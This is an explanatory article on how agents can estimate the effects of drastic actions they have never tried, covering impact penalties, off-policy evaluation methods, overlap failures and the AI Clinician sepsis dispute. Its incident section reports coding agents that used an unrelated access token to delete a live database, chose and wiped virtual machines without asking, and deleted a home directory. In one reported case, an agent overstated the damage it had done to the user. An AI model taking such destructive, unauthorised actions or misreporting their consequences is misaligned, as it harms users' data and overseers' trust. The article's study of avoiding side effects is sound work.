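# Predicting the Effects of Untried High-Impact Actions to Avoid Side Effects

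## Judging an action without taking it

In research on artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change that an agent causes, that its task did not call for, and that people may mind. An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model with access to a company's servers. To avoid side effects, an agent needs some estimate of what each action would do before taking it. For everyday actions, the estimate comes from experience. High-impact actions are those that greatly change what anyone can do or achieve afterwards, often irreversibly. Experience of these is usually missing, because the people whose behaviour the agent learns from mostly had good reason not to take them.

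If an agent tries a drastic action to learn its effect, any damage is already done, but if it never tries the action, it collects no data on it and may keep misjudging it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has traditionally relied on trying things, and in a video game a dangerous action only loses some points. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that common exploration methods either pick actions at random or treat unexplored actions optimistically, so they make no attempt to avoid dangerous ones.

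Learning theory has the same gap. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. In the standard model of online learning, where an agent improves while it works, actions have no permanent effect on the environment. Reinforcement learning theory does allow permanent effects, but it typically assumes either that no action is irreversible or that the agent starts afresh each "episode". An agent outside the laboratory has no guarantee of a fresh start. Backups are an attempt to provide one, but the agent may be wrong about whether they will survive its next action.

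### A deletion nobody asked for

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and customer records. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which follows the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment (a test version of the software, where developers can make mistakes safely) when it hit a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command, which deleted the volume and the live data on it in nine seconds.

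The agent appears to have mispredicted what the command would do. The heise online article *AI agent deletes data* reported that, when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether other environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence about what happened inside the model, since language models readily produce apologetic and plausible explanations after the fact. But Railway's version is compatible with the agent's explanation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's behalf that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it had taken deletion for a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated.

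Abdelwahab's account also shows that the effect of an action can depend heavily on circumstances that are easy to miss. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the programming interface, where the same deletion ran immediately and could not be undone. Someone with years of experience with the dashboard would have wrongly expected the interface to allow an undo too. The extent of the damage was also unclear at first. heise online described PocketOS operating from a three-month-old backup, but Railway, which keeps separate disaster backups, later restored the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

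There have been other such incidents. In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted data from a user's live production database. It then overstated the damage, telling the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup that may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI reported that the absolute rate of such behaviour was low, though higher than for the preceding model. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of other reports in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). He said the model had tried to create a temporary directory by redefining the setting that names a user's home directory,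 and had then deleted the home directory by mistake. Coding agents delete things routinely, but in these incidents they applied that operation to objects on which it had a quite different effect.

### States, actions and side effects

Researchers usually describe such situations with a Markov decision process, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses for a set of small test environments. A Markov decision process has four main parts. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *transition rule* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. A *reward* is a number the agent receives for what it did, and the agent's objective is to maximize its total reward.

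A *policy* gives the probability that the agent will choose each action in each state. The *action value*, written $Q(s,a)$ and often called the Q-value, is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following its policy from then on. If its action values are correct, the agent can choose well, as measured by its reward, just by taking the action with the highest value. Predicting what an untried action would do is therefore partly a matter of estimating its action value without any experience of taking it.

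Correct values do not prevent side effects if the reward leaves out things that matter. The standard example comes from Amodei and colleagues. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward covers only the box, it in effect gives the vase no value, and the robot will probably knock the vase over because going around it takes longer. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets, walls and other objects, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible.

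Leike and colleagues built a version of this on a small grid. The agent receives 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, and a box blocks the way. If the agent pushes the box down, the box ends up in a corner and can never be moved back. A slightly longer route lets the agent push it to the right, where it stays movable. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but a second score, hidden from the agent, deducts 10 points for leaving it in a corner and 5 for leaving it against a wall. The grid resets after each episode, so the agent can push the box into the corner thousands of times during training without lasting harm. This makes the grid useful for studying badly specified rewards, but it also means the agent doesn't have to judge the push before trying it.

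### What an impact penalty has to predict

Instead of listing everything the agent should leave alone, a designer can charge it for changing things in general. This is an impact penalty, also called an impact regularizer. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave a general form that covers most proposals. Slightly simplified, it is

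$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote down. The baseline $b_t$ is the state the world would be in under some default course of events, usually one in which the agent does nothing. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and proposals differ mainly in how they define it. The coefficient $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the penalty per unit of deviation. There is no penalty when $\lambda$ is zero, and if $\lambda$ is very high, the agent's best choice may be to do nothing.

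An agent can observe $s_t$ only after it acts. To use the penalty in deciding whether to act, it has to predict two states: the one that would follow the action and the one that would follow doing nothing. The second prediction is also nontrivial, because the world changes by itself and inaction can be drastic. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash.

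Still, the effects of inaction are usually easier to learn from records than the effects of drastic actions, because people and machines leave things alone most of the time and so produce more data on inaction. Raising $\lambda$ does not make up for the scarce data on drastic actions. If the agent wrongly predicts that a deletion will change nothing, the predicted deviation is zero, and multiplying it by a larger $\lambda$ still gives zero.

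### Learning from what others did

Statisticians who study cause and effect use the term *potential outcome* for the result that would follow if someone took a particular action in a particular case. A server on a given morning has one potential outcome if someone deletes its archives and another if everyone leaves them alone, but only one of these can ever be observed. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) uses the phrase to explain why any conclusion about effects needs outcomes from many units. More data on the same case cannot remove the limitation, which *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) calls logical rather than merely statistical.

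The results of comparable servers that received the other action can stand in for the result nobody saw. This requires that such servers exist. It also assumes, among other things, that an action on one server does not affect another. A shared storage volume would violate that assumption.

When the borrowed results come from someone else's decisions, there are two policies to distinguish. The *logging policy* is the rule or habit by which people or programs chose the actions in the recorded data. The *target policy* is the one whose results we want to know before using it. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under the logging policy to estimate the target policy's *value*, the average reward it would earn. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, described its use at content platforms. A firm has records of what its old system recommended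 and whether users pressed play, and it wants to know how a new system would have done before showing it to anyone.

Douglas and colleagues assumed that the firm can design its logging policy, and they stressed that the policy must cover the actions the target policy may take. A platform can do this by showing some users an odd podcast and accepting the loss of a few clicks, but an operator cannot reasonably delete some customers' archives at random to improve the records.

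### Sixty purges on the wrong servers

Suppose a company wants an agent to take over server maintenance by learning from 10,000 logged decisions by human operators. When storage runs low, an operator can wait, compress the archives or delete them. The company measures the loss from a decision as the share of files that are gone when someone later needs them.

| | Test servers | Production servers |
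|---|---|---|
| Logged decisions | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Wait | 5,400 (90%) | 3,640 (91%) |
| Compress | 540 (9%) | 360 (9%) |
| Purge | 60 (1%) | 0 (0%) |
| Average loss after a purge | 0.05 | 0.90 (nobody in the example knows this) |

The operators' habits are the logging policy. The agent's proposed way of acting, which may include purging production servers, is the target policy. An impact penalty with waiting as its baseline compares the effects of purging with the effects of waiting. The log has 9,040 records of operators waiting but only 60 of purges, all on test servers.

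Purging a test server is a *rarely tried* action. Sixty results give a rough estimate, and more records of the same kind will improve it, though the number needed can be large. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues with 10,000 possible recommendations, it took 100,000 records spread evenly over all of them to match the accuracy of 1,000 records from a logging policy that concentrated on ten promising ones.

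Purging a production server is an action *never tried in this kind of situation*. Collecting more records would not help, because the same operators with the same habits would still never purge a production server in another four million decisions. The 60 purges on test servers give an estimated loss of 0.05, but the true figure is 18 times as high. Using that estimate for production servers relies entirely on the assumption that the two kinds of server are alike in what matters, and nothing in the log contradicts this assumption.

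Other actions have *never been tried anywhere*. Suppose the agent could also reformat the disks. No operator has done that on any server, so the agent has no number to carry over, not even a misleading one. Reformatting the disks and the production purge are both untried actions, meaning the data the agent learns from has no examples of them in the kind of situation at hand.

How an action is classified depends partly on what the log records and how the action is described. If the log had no column for the type of server, purging would appear in 60 of 10,000 cases, or 0.6%, with an average loss of 0.05. It would look rarely tried, and an analyst couldn't tell that the log contained no purges of production servers. Similarly, "deleting a volume" was familiar at Railway, but deleting one through a particular interface had a different effect.

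Plaut and colleagues saw no hope for an agent that can learn only by trying things, because it cannot tell beforehand whether an untried action will bring "paradise or disaster". Few agents are in that position, though, and Plaut and colleagues went on to study one that can ask a mentor for help. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of an agent that can learn about tigers by buying a tiger or by buying a book about them. It needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. For the maintenance agent, the safer source might be a list of the files that customers still open, but the operators' log contains nothing of that sort.

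## Estimating an action's effect from records of other behaviour

We can use the 60 logged purges to estimate the effect of purging on test servers, but not to establish anything with certainty about production servers. Suppose the company wants to know what would happen if the agent followed the policy "always purge" on test servers alone. In 5,940 of the 6,000 logged decisions on test servers, the operators did something else.

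Most methods of off-policy evaluation either predict the outcomes that nobody recorded or give the recorded outcomes different weights. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) calls these approaches imputation and reweighting. Doubly robust estimators combine the two. In the formulas below, the log has $n$ records. Record $i$ contains a situation $s_i$, the action $a_i$ that the operator took, and the outcome $r_i$, which can be a reward or, as here, a loss. The logging policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid s)$, and the target policy takes it with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$.

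### Predicting the missing outcomes

The *direct method* starts with an outcome model $\hat q(s,a)$, which predicts the average outcome of action $a$ in situation $s$. The model can be anything from a table of averages to a neural network. The analyst goes through the recorded situations, takes the prediction for whatever the target policy would do in each, and averages:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a)$$

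For "always purge", the inner sum has a single term, the predicted loss from a purge. If the model predicts the average loss over the 60 logged purges, it predicts 0.05 for every test server, so the estimate is 0.05.

Most models also use details such as the age of the files, which can introduce bias. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, pointed out that analysts fit the outcome model without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly in cases that don't matter for evaluating that policy. Because operators waited in 90% of the test-server records, the best way to reduce the total error of a model with limited flexibility may be to fit the outcomes of waiting, even if this makes predictions for purges worse.

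### Reweighting the recorded outcomes

*Importance weighting* needs no outcome model. It multiplies each recorded outcome by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action:

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

The operators purged in 1% of test-server decisions and the target policy purges every time, so each logged purge gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. In effect, it represents itself and 99 decisions in which the operators chose something else. Waits and compressions get a weight of zero because the target policy never takes those actions. The estimate is 60 × 100 × 0.05 / 6,000 = 0.05.

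If the probabilities are correct, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many logs. Any single log can still mislead. If the operators had happened to purge 72 times, with the same average loss, the estimate would have been 0.06, although purging was no more harmful. *Self-normalised* importance weighting avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

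This gives 0.05 for either log. The price is some bias in small samples, which analysts usually accept in exchange for the lower variance.

### How much evidence is in 6,000 decisions

The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision as the weighted ones. The usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

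For "always purge", the effective sample is 6,000² / (60 × 100²) = 60. The 5,940 other decisions contribute nothing to the weighted estimate. The effective sample equals the number of purges because every purge has the same weight. If one purge had ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample would fall to about 30.

Sixty records may be enough to estimate an average, but they are too few to learn much from about rare disasters. Suppose none of the 60 purges wiped out an archive that someone badly needed. If such disasters happen at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in 60 independent purges is $(1-p)^{60}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 4.9%. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. After $n$ trials without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about $3/n$, which here is 3/60, or 5%. At that rate, purging on all 6,000 occasions would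 cause about 300 disasters.

To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 purges without a disaster. Operators purge only 1% of the time, so that would take about 300,000 decisions on test servers. Better weighting cannot reduce that number, because the log contains no disasters to weight.

### Combining a model with weights

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

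$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a) + w_i\bigl(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The last bracket is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts a loss of 0.20 for every purge, and the actual loss from the logged purges is on average 0.15 lower. Multiplying each difference by 100, adding up the results for the 60 purges and dividing by 6,000 gives a correction of −0.15, which brings the estimate back to 0.05.

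Now suppose the model is right but the analyst wrongly believes that operators purge 2% of the time, so each purge gets a weight of 50. A correct model's errors average zero, and they still average zero when multiplied by the wrong weight. The table shows all four cases, using plain importance weighting.

| Predicted loss from a purge | Assumed purge rate | Direct method | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
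|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (right) | 1% (right) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 (wrong) | 1% (right) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 (right) | 2% (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 (wrong) | 2% (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

Let $\Delta$ be the error of the outcome model and $\delta = 1 - \pi_0/\hat\pi_0$ the relative error in the logging probability $\pi_0$, where $\hat\pi_0$ is the analyst's estimate of it. Dudík and colleagues proved that, in general, the direct method has a bias of $\Delta$ and the doubly robust estimator a bias of $\Delta\delta$, both averaged over situations. In the last row of the table, the doubly robust bias is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. If both errors are small, their product is smaller still. But the doubly robust estimator isn't always the best of the three, since plain weighting is off by only 0.025 in the same row.

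A poor model also adds noise to the doubly robust estimate. When the purge rate is 1%, the variance formula derived by Dudík and colleagues contains a term equal to 99 times the squared outcome for plain weighting and 99 times the squared model error for the doubly robust estimator. With correct weights, chance variation in the number of purges gives the plain weighted estimate a standard deviation of about 0.006, and gives the doubly robust estimate one of about 0.019 if the model is off by 0.15.

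### When operators know more than the log

All these estimators depend on assumptions about how the records came about. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, states the standard ones for single decisions:

- *Consistency*: the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the action on record. This fails if one label covers different operations, as with Railway's two ways of deleting a volume.
- *Unconfoundedness*, or no hidden common cause: among cases with the same recorded situation, the choice of action is unrelated to what each action would have led to.
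- *Overlap*: every action that the target policy may take had a positive chance of appearing in the log in the same kind of situation. Production purges violate this, since their weight would require a division by zero.

A hidden common cause, or confounder, is a factor that influences both the choice of action and its outcome but is missing from the records. Suppose a fifth of the test servers hold unfinished experiments. Purging one of these would cause a loss of 0.80, compared with 0.05 for any other server. The operators learn from the researchers which servers hold experiments and never purge them, but the log doesn't record which servers these are.

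All 60 logged purges then come from the safe servers and average 0.05. Every estimator above returns 0.05 if the analyst uses the observed 1% purge rate. The true average loss from "always purge" would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20, four times as high. The doubly robust estimator does not correct this because its model and weights both come from the same incomplete log. The effective sample size is still 60, so it does not reveal the error. Overlap has also failed on the servers with experiments, but an analyst who cannot tell these servers apart cannot detect this.

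Drastic actions will tend to look safer than they are in records of careful operators, who take them only when they have good reason to expect no harm. In medicine the bias is often the opposite. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so the treatment can look harmful even if it helps. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) stressed that no statistical test can establish that the data include every confounder. Someone who knows the work has to judge whether anything important is missing. For the server log, this would mean asking the operators how they decided when to purge.

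### Long sequences of decisions

So far each decision has stood alone. A maintenance agent would act on the same server night after night, and a purge on Monday changes what anyone can do on Tuesday. To evaluate a policy over such a history, importance weighting multiplies the ratios from all the steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the target policy always takes an action that the operators take half of the time, the ratio is 2. Over 20 such steps the weight becomes $2^{20}$, or about a million, and only about one history in a million matches the target policy at every step. A log of 10,000 histories would probably contain none. The variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the two policies differ only moderately at each one.

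The direct method avoids this multiplication. *Fitted Q-evaluation*, a widely used version for sequences, learns the action value $Q(s,a)$ of the target policy. For each recorded step, it adds the reward to the current estimate of the next state's value under the target policy. It then refits $Q$ to these sums and repeats. The variance is usually much lower, but an error in the estimate for one state spreads to the estimates for all the states that lead to it.

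*High-confidence off-policy evaluation* reports a limit instead of a single estimate, such as a loss that the policy will stay below with 95% confidence. The company would deploy the policy only if this limit were acceptable. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to calculate such a limit, requires only that outcomes are independent and lie in a known range. For the 60 test-server purges, with losses between 0 and 1, it gives a limit of about 0.21 on the average loss. For the plain weighted outcomes, which range from 0 to 100, the limit is about 1.6, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1.

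Analysts can get tighter limits with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded cases and measures how much the estimate varies. But if the records show 60 purges and no disasters, every new sample will also have no disasters, so the bootstrap would give an upper limit of zero on the disaster rate, whereas the rule of three gives 5%.

*Marginalised* importance weights avoid the problem of long histories by comparing how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there, rather than the probabilities of whole histories. If the target policy leaves servers nearly full twice as often as the operators do, and purges nearly full servers ten times as often, the weight of such a purge is 20, whether the history has five steps or 500. But the analyst must estimate how often the target policy would reach each state from a log in which nobody followed that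 policy. The state must also include everything about the past that affects the future.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these methods concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained an agent, the AI Clinician, on hospital records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Every four hours, the agent assigned each patient to one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses. Its reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. On records of 79,073 intensive-care admissions not used in training, self-normalised importance weighting gave a median value of 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the agent's.

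Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models behind the published results. They attributed this partly to the weighting, which gives almost no weight to a record when the agent's advice differs greatly from what the clinicians did. The deaths of very sick patients can therefore have little effect on an agent's score if it recommends something the clinicians did not do. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* similarly notes that a policy of never treating critical patients could receive a misleadingly high value, because clinicians rarely withhold treatment from them and the records of those who died would drop out of the estimate.

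Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system without access to the original code, using 5,366 patients. They gave the example of a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This part of the critique is weaker because they had selected a sicker group of patients and used one-hour steps. The original agent also recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while clinicians gave them 17% of the time.

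Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two others from the AI Clinician team, had encountered similar problems with data on 19,275 sepsis patients. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, but the data included no comparable untreated patients to show that going without treatment was worse. Estimates of the policies' values didn't reliably reveal the problem. Values had to lie between −100 and 100, but the estimates from unnormalised weighting varied by many orders of magnitude more. A model-based estimate was about 70, although a value of 50 already corresponded to no deaths.

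A later paper by the same group, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), measured the shortage of evidence for one learned sepsis policy and found that a test set of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. It concluded that such methods would be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

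Komorowski and colleagues had reported more agreement on single doses. Patients received a vasopressor dose very close to the agent's suggestion 58% of the time, and a similarly close dose of fluids about 36% of the time. But the weighting depends on agreement over a whole course of treatment, so these figures don't show whether the evaluation had enough data. Even if clinicians had a 50% chance of agreeing with the agent at each of 13 steps, independently of the other steps, only one history in 8,192 would match throughout.

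Later clinical studies have run into the same limit. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative, reported effective samples of 3 out of 2,531 patients in one group and 8 out of 274 in another. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* had an effective sample of more than half of the data, because its system gave advice only where clinicians treated similar patients in several different ways. That restriction is sensible for a medical adviser, but it makes the estimate reliable by excluding unusual actions.

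### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2026

Researchers cannot learn the true value of a policy that nobody followed from studies of real patients. Benchmarks use simulators so that researchers can run the target policy and compare the result with the estimate. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known benchmark, DOPE, in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*. It uses simulated robots and mazes, with between 10 and 96 target policies per task. None of the six kinds of method they tested came close to perfect. These included fitted Q-evaluation, learned models of the environment, doubly robust estimation, and plain and marginalised importance weighting.

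Estimates were much more accurate at ranking the target policies when the data covered those policies' behaviour well. The rank correlation between estimated and true values, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.69 on tasks with broad data from policies similar to the targets and 0.25 on tasks with narrower or less similar data. Fitted Q-evaluation and learned models clearly beat the weighting methods on the broad data, but plain weighting and doubly robust estimation ordered the policies better than one leading version of fitted Q-evaluation on the narrower or less similar data. In some tasks where fitted Q-evaluation did badly, it greatly overestimated the value of poor policies, which is dangerous if an agent is using the estimates to decide whether to do something drastic.

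The weighting methods in DOPE were at a disadvantage because they had to estimate the logging probabilities from the data. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and obtained more accurate weighted and doubly robust estimates. Recommendation systems can often record these probabilities, but human operators don't record how likely they were to purge.

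These results are no longer recent, but the older estimators remain the standard for comparison. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) introduced a method based on a generative model of behaviour and compared it with fitted Q-evaluation, importance weighting, doubly robust estimation and other methods. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) reported that a nonparametric estimator consistently outperformed its competitors across sample sizes, in experiments that used the true logging probabilities.

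Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, compares three estimators for single decisions about whom to treat on a fixed budget. Where Li knew the true values, the typical relative error was 0.029 for the direct method, 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.057 for importance weighting. When Li estimated the logging probabilities instead of using the true ones, the share of test settings in which importance weighting was off by more than 10% rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the estimation model. The doubly robust estimator's results hardly changed. On one synthetic dataset, a cruder outcome model raised the direct method's error from 0.036 to 0.099, but the doubly robust estimator's only from 0.037 to 0.049. This supports using the doubly robust estimator by default, provided that either the outcome model or the logging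 probabilities are credible.

Li also tested effective sample size as a warning sign. It distinguished risky logs from safe ones fairly well, but was a poor guide to which of several policies to trust within a single log. When Li replaced the logging probabilities with one overall treatment rate, the settings with the highest apparent effective sample size had the largest errors.

Confounding can make a learned policy look better than it is even when the analyst doesn't rely on weighting. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated learned policies for stroke treatment on 44,894 patients. Although there were only two decisions per patient, weighting left an effective sample of 0.21% of the data, or about 94 patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation instead. The reward was based on disability after three months, with a penalty for early deterioration. By this measure,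 the learned policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0101, a statistically significant margin. But both parts of the reward largely reflected how ill patients were on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' initial condition, the advantage fell by three quarters to 0.0025, which was indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment may also have removed some of the real treatment effect, but Rhee estimates only about 27% of it.

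Rhee also compared fitted Q-evaluation with a common shortcut, in which analysts take a policy's value from the action values it learned in training. The shortcut gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large. An agent that chooses actions by their learned values is likely to pick actions whose values are overestimated, so those values are a poor check on its choices.

The hardest logs in Li's benchmark still had more overlap than the server example. Li set a minimum logging probability of 2%, which capped every weight at 50. In the server example, even purges of test servers fall below that minimum, at 1%.

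## What fails when the records never contain the action

The log contains no purges of production servers, so there are no results to weight, however carefully an analyst does it.

In symbols, the overlap condition that fails here is

$$\pi_0(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \pi(a \mid s) > 0$$

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call this "full support" in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. An analyst could use the server log to evaluate a policy that purges test servers and waits on production servers, but not one that purges both.

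### Never allowed, or just never happened

An action can be missing from a log because it was impossible or forbidden in that kind of situation, or because it could have happened but by chance did not. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) call these deterministic and stochastic failures, here called structural and chance failures.

The same data often fit both a population in which people of a certain kind always take an action and one in which a few of them don't. Zivich and colleagues gave an invented sample in which all 15 people in one subgroup took some action. People of that kind might always take it, or 1% of them might not. In the second case, the researchers call an analyst whose sample includes none of that 1% "unlucky". But the chance of finding none among 15 people is $0.99^{15}$, or 86%, so the analyst should expect this result in either population.

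The server log has the same ambiguity. By the rule of three, 4,000 production decisions without a purge are compatible with any purge rate up to about 0.075%. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000 rather than zero, another four million decisions would contain about 2,000 production purges. The analyst can't tell from the log which is the case, but could find out by asking whether the operators' accounts have permission to purge production servers.

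In medicine, a structural failure sometimes means that the question makes little sense. Zivich and colleagues gave the example of the effect of pregnancy on heart disease among all residents of the United States, many of whom cannot become pregnant. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions a "philosophic difficulty" in thinking about potential outcomes for people who could never receive a treatment. Production purges do not have this difficulty because the agent can issue the command, and the average loss would be 0.90. That loss is missing from the log only because of the operators' habits.

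### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the harmless world, purging a production server never removes a file that anyone needs later, so the loss is 0. In the disaster world, purging one always causes a loss of 1. Everything else is the same in both, including the mix of servers, the operators' habits and the results of all other actions.

If decisions are independent, the probability of a log with $n$ records is

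$$P(\text{log}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i)\,\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)\,P(r_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The two worlds differ only in the last factor, and only for purges of production servers. A log that contains such a purge has probability zero in both worlds, because $\pi_0$ gives the purge probability zero. Any other log has the same factors in both worlds, and so the same probability. Every possible log is therefore equally likely in both worlds.

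An estimator is a rule for turning a log into a number, so it gives the same answer for the same log, whichever world the log came from. For "always purge" on all servers, the correct answer is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03 in the harmless world and 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43 in the disaster world. An estimate of 0.23 is off by 0.20 in both worlds, and any other estimate is off by more than 0.20 in at least one, regardless of the method or the number of records.

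The argument covers only what follows from the log. Anyone who knows what production servers are for would think the harmless world very unlikely, but that knowledge doesn't come from the log. An analyst can also rule out both worlds by assuming that a purge does equal harm on both kinds of server, but that assumption is false in the example.

The same gap appears in the definition of a conditional probability. The probability of a loss $r$, given a purge of a production server, is

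$$P(r \mid \text{purge}, \text{production}) = \frac{P(r, \text{purge}, \text{production})}{P(\text{purge}, \text{production})}$$

The numerator and denominator are both zero under the logging policy, so the expression is undefined.

### Why no error message appears

The usual estimators mostly return a number instead of stopping when they have to divide by zero. The table shows their results for "always purge" on all 10,000 decisions, with an outcome model that predicts the average of the 60 logged purges in every case.

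| Method | Estimated loss | Loss it implies for production purges |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.03 | 0 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Direct method | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Truth | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Plain weighting never divides by zero, because it divides only by the logging probabilities of actions in the log, which are all positive. The 60 purges get a weight of 100 each, and the estimate is 60 × 100 × 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.03. The 4,000 production decisions add nothing to the sum but still count in the 10,000, which has the same effect as recording a loss of zero for each. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that the bias of plain weighting equals minus the expected reward from the unsupported actions. With losses in place of rewards, the bias is −0.4 × 0.90 = −0.36, which equals 0.03 − 0.39.

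Whether this makes the policy look good or bad depends on whether the company records the share of needed files lost or the share that survived. If it recorded the share that survived, logged purges would average 0.95, and plain weighting would estimate that 57% of the files survive, which means a loss of 0.43. That is the correct answer for the disaster world, while the estimate from recording the share lost is correct for the harmless world.

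The bias can also make a learner choose the wrong policy. Sachdeva and colleagues described a case with rewards between −1 and 0, in which one policy is worth −0.1 and another −0.7. If the worse policy takes unsupported actions at least 60% of the time, a learner that maximises the plain weighted estimate may choose it even with unlimited data.

A simple check is whether the importance weights average about 1, as correct weights should. Here they add up to 6,000 over 10,000 records, an average of 0.6. The missing 0.4 is the share of decisions in which the target policy takes an action that the log has no examples of in that situation. Self-normalised weighting divides by the 6,000, so the final estimate no longer shows this shortfall. The check can also fail if the analyst gets the logging probabilities wrong. If the analyst ignores the type of server and uses the overall purge rate of 0.6%,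 each purge gets a weight of about 167 and the weights average exactly 1. Plain weighting then gives 0.05, and the check does not reveal the problem.

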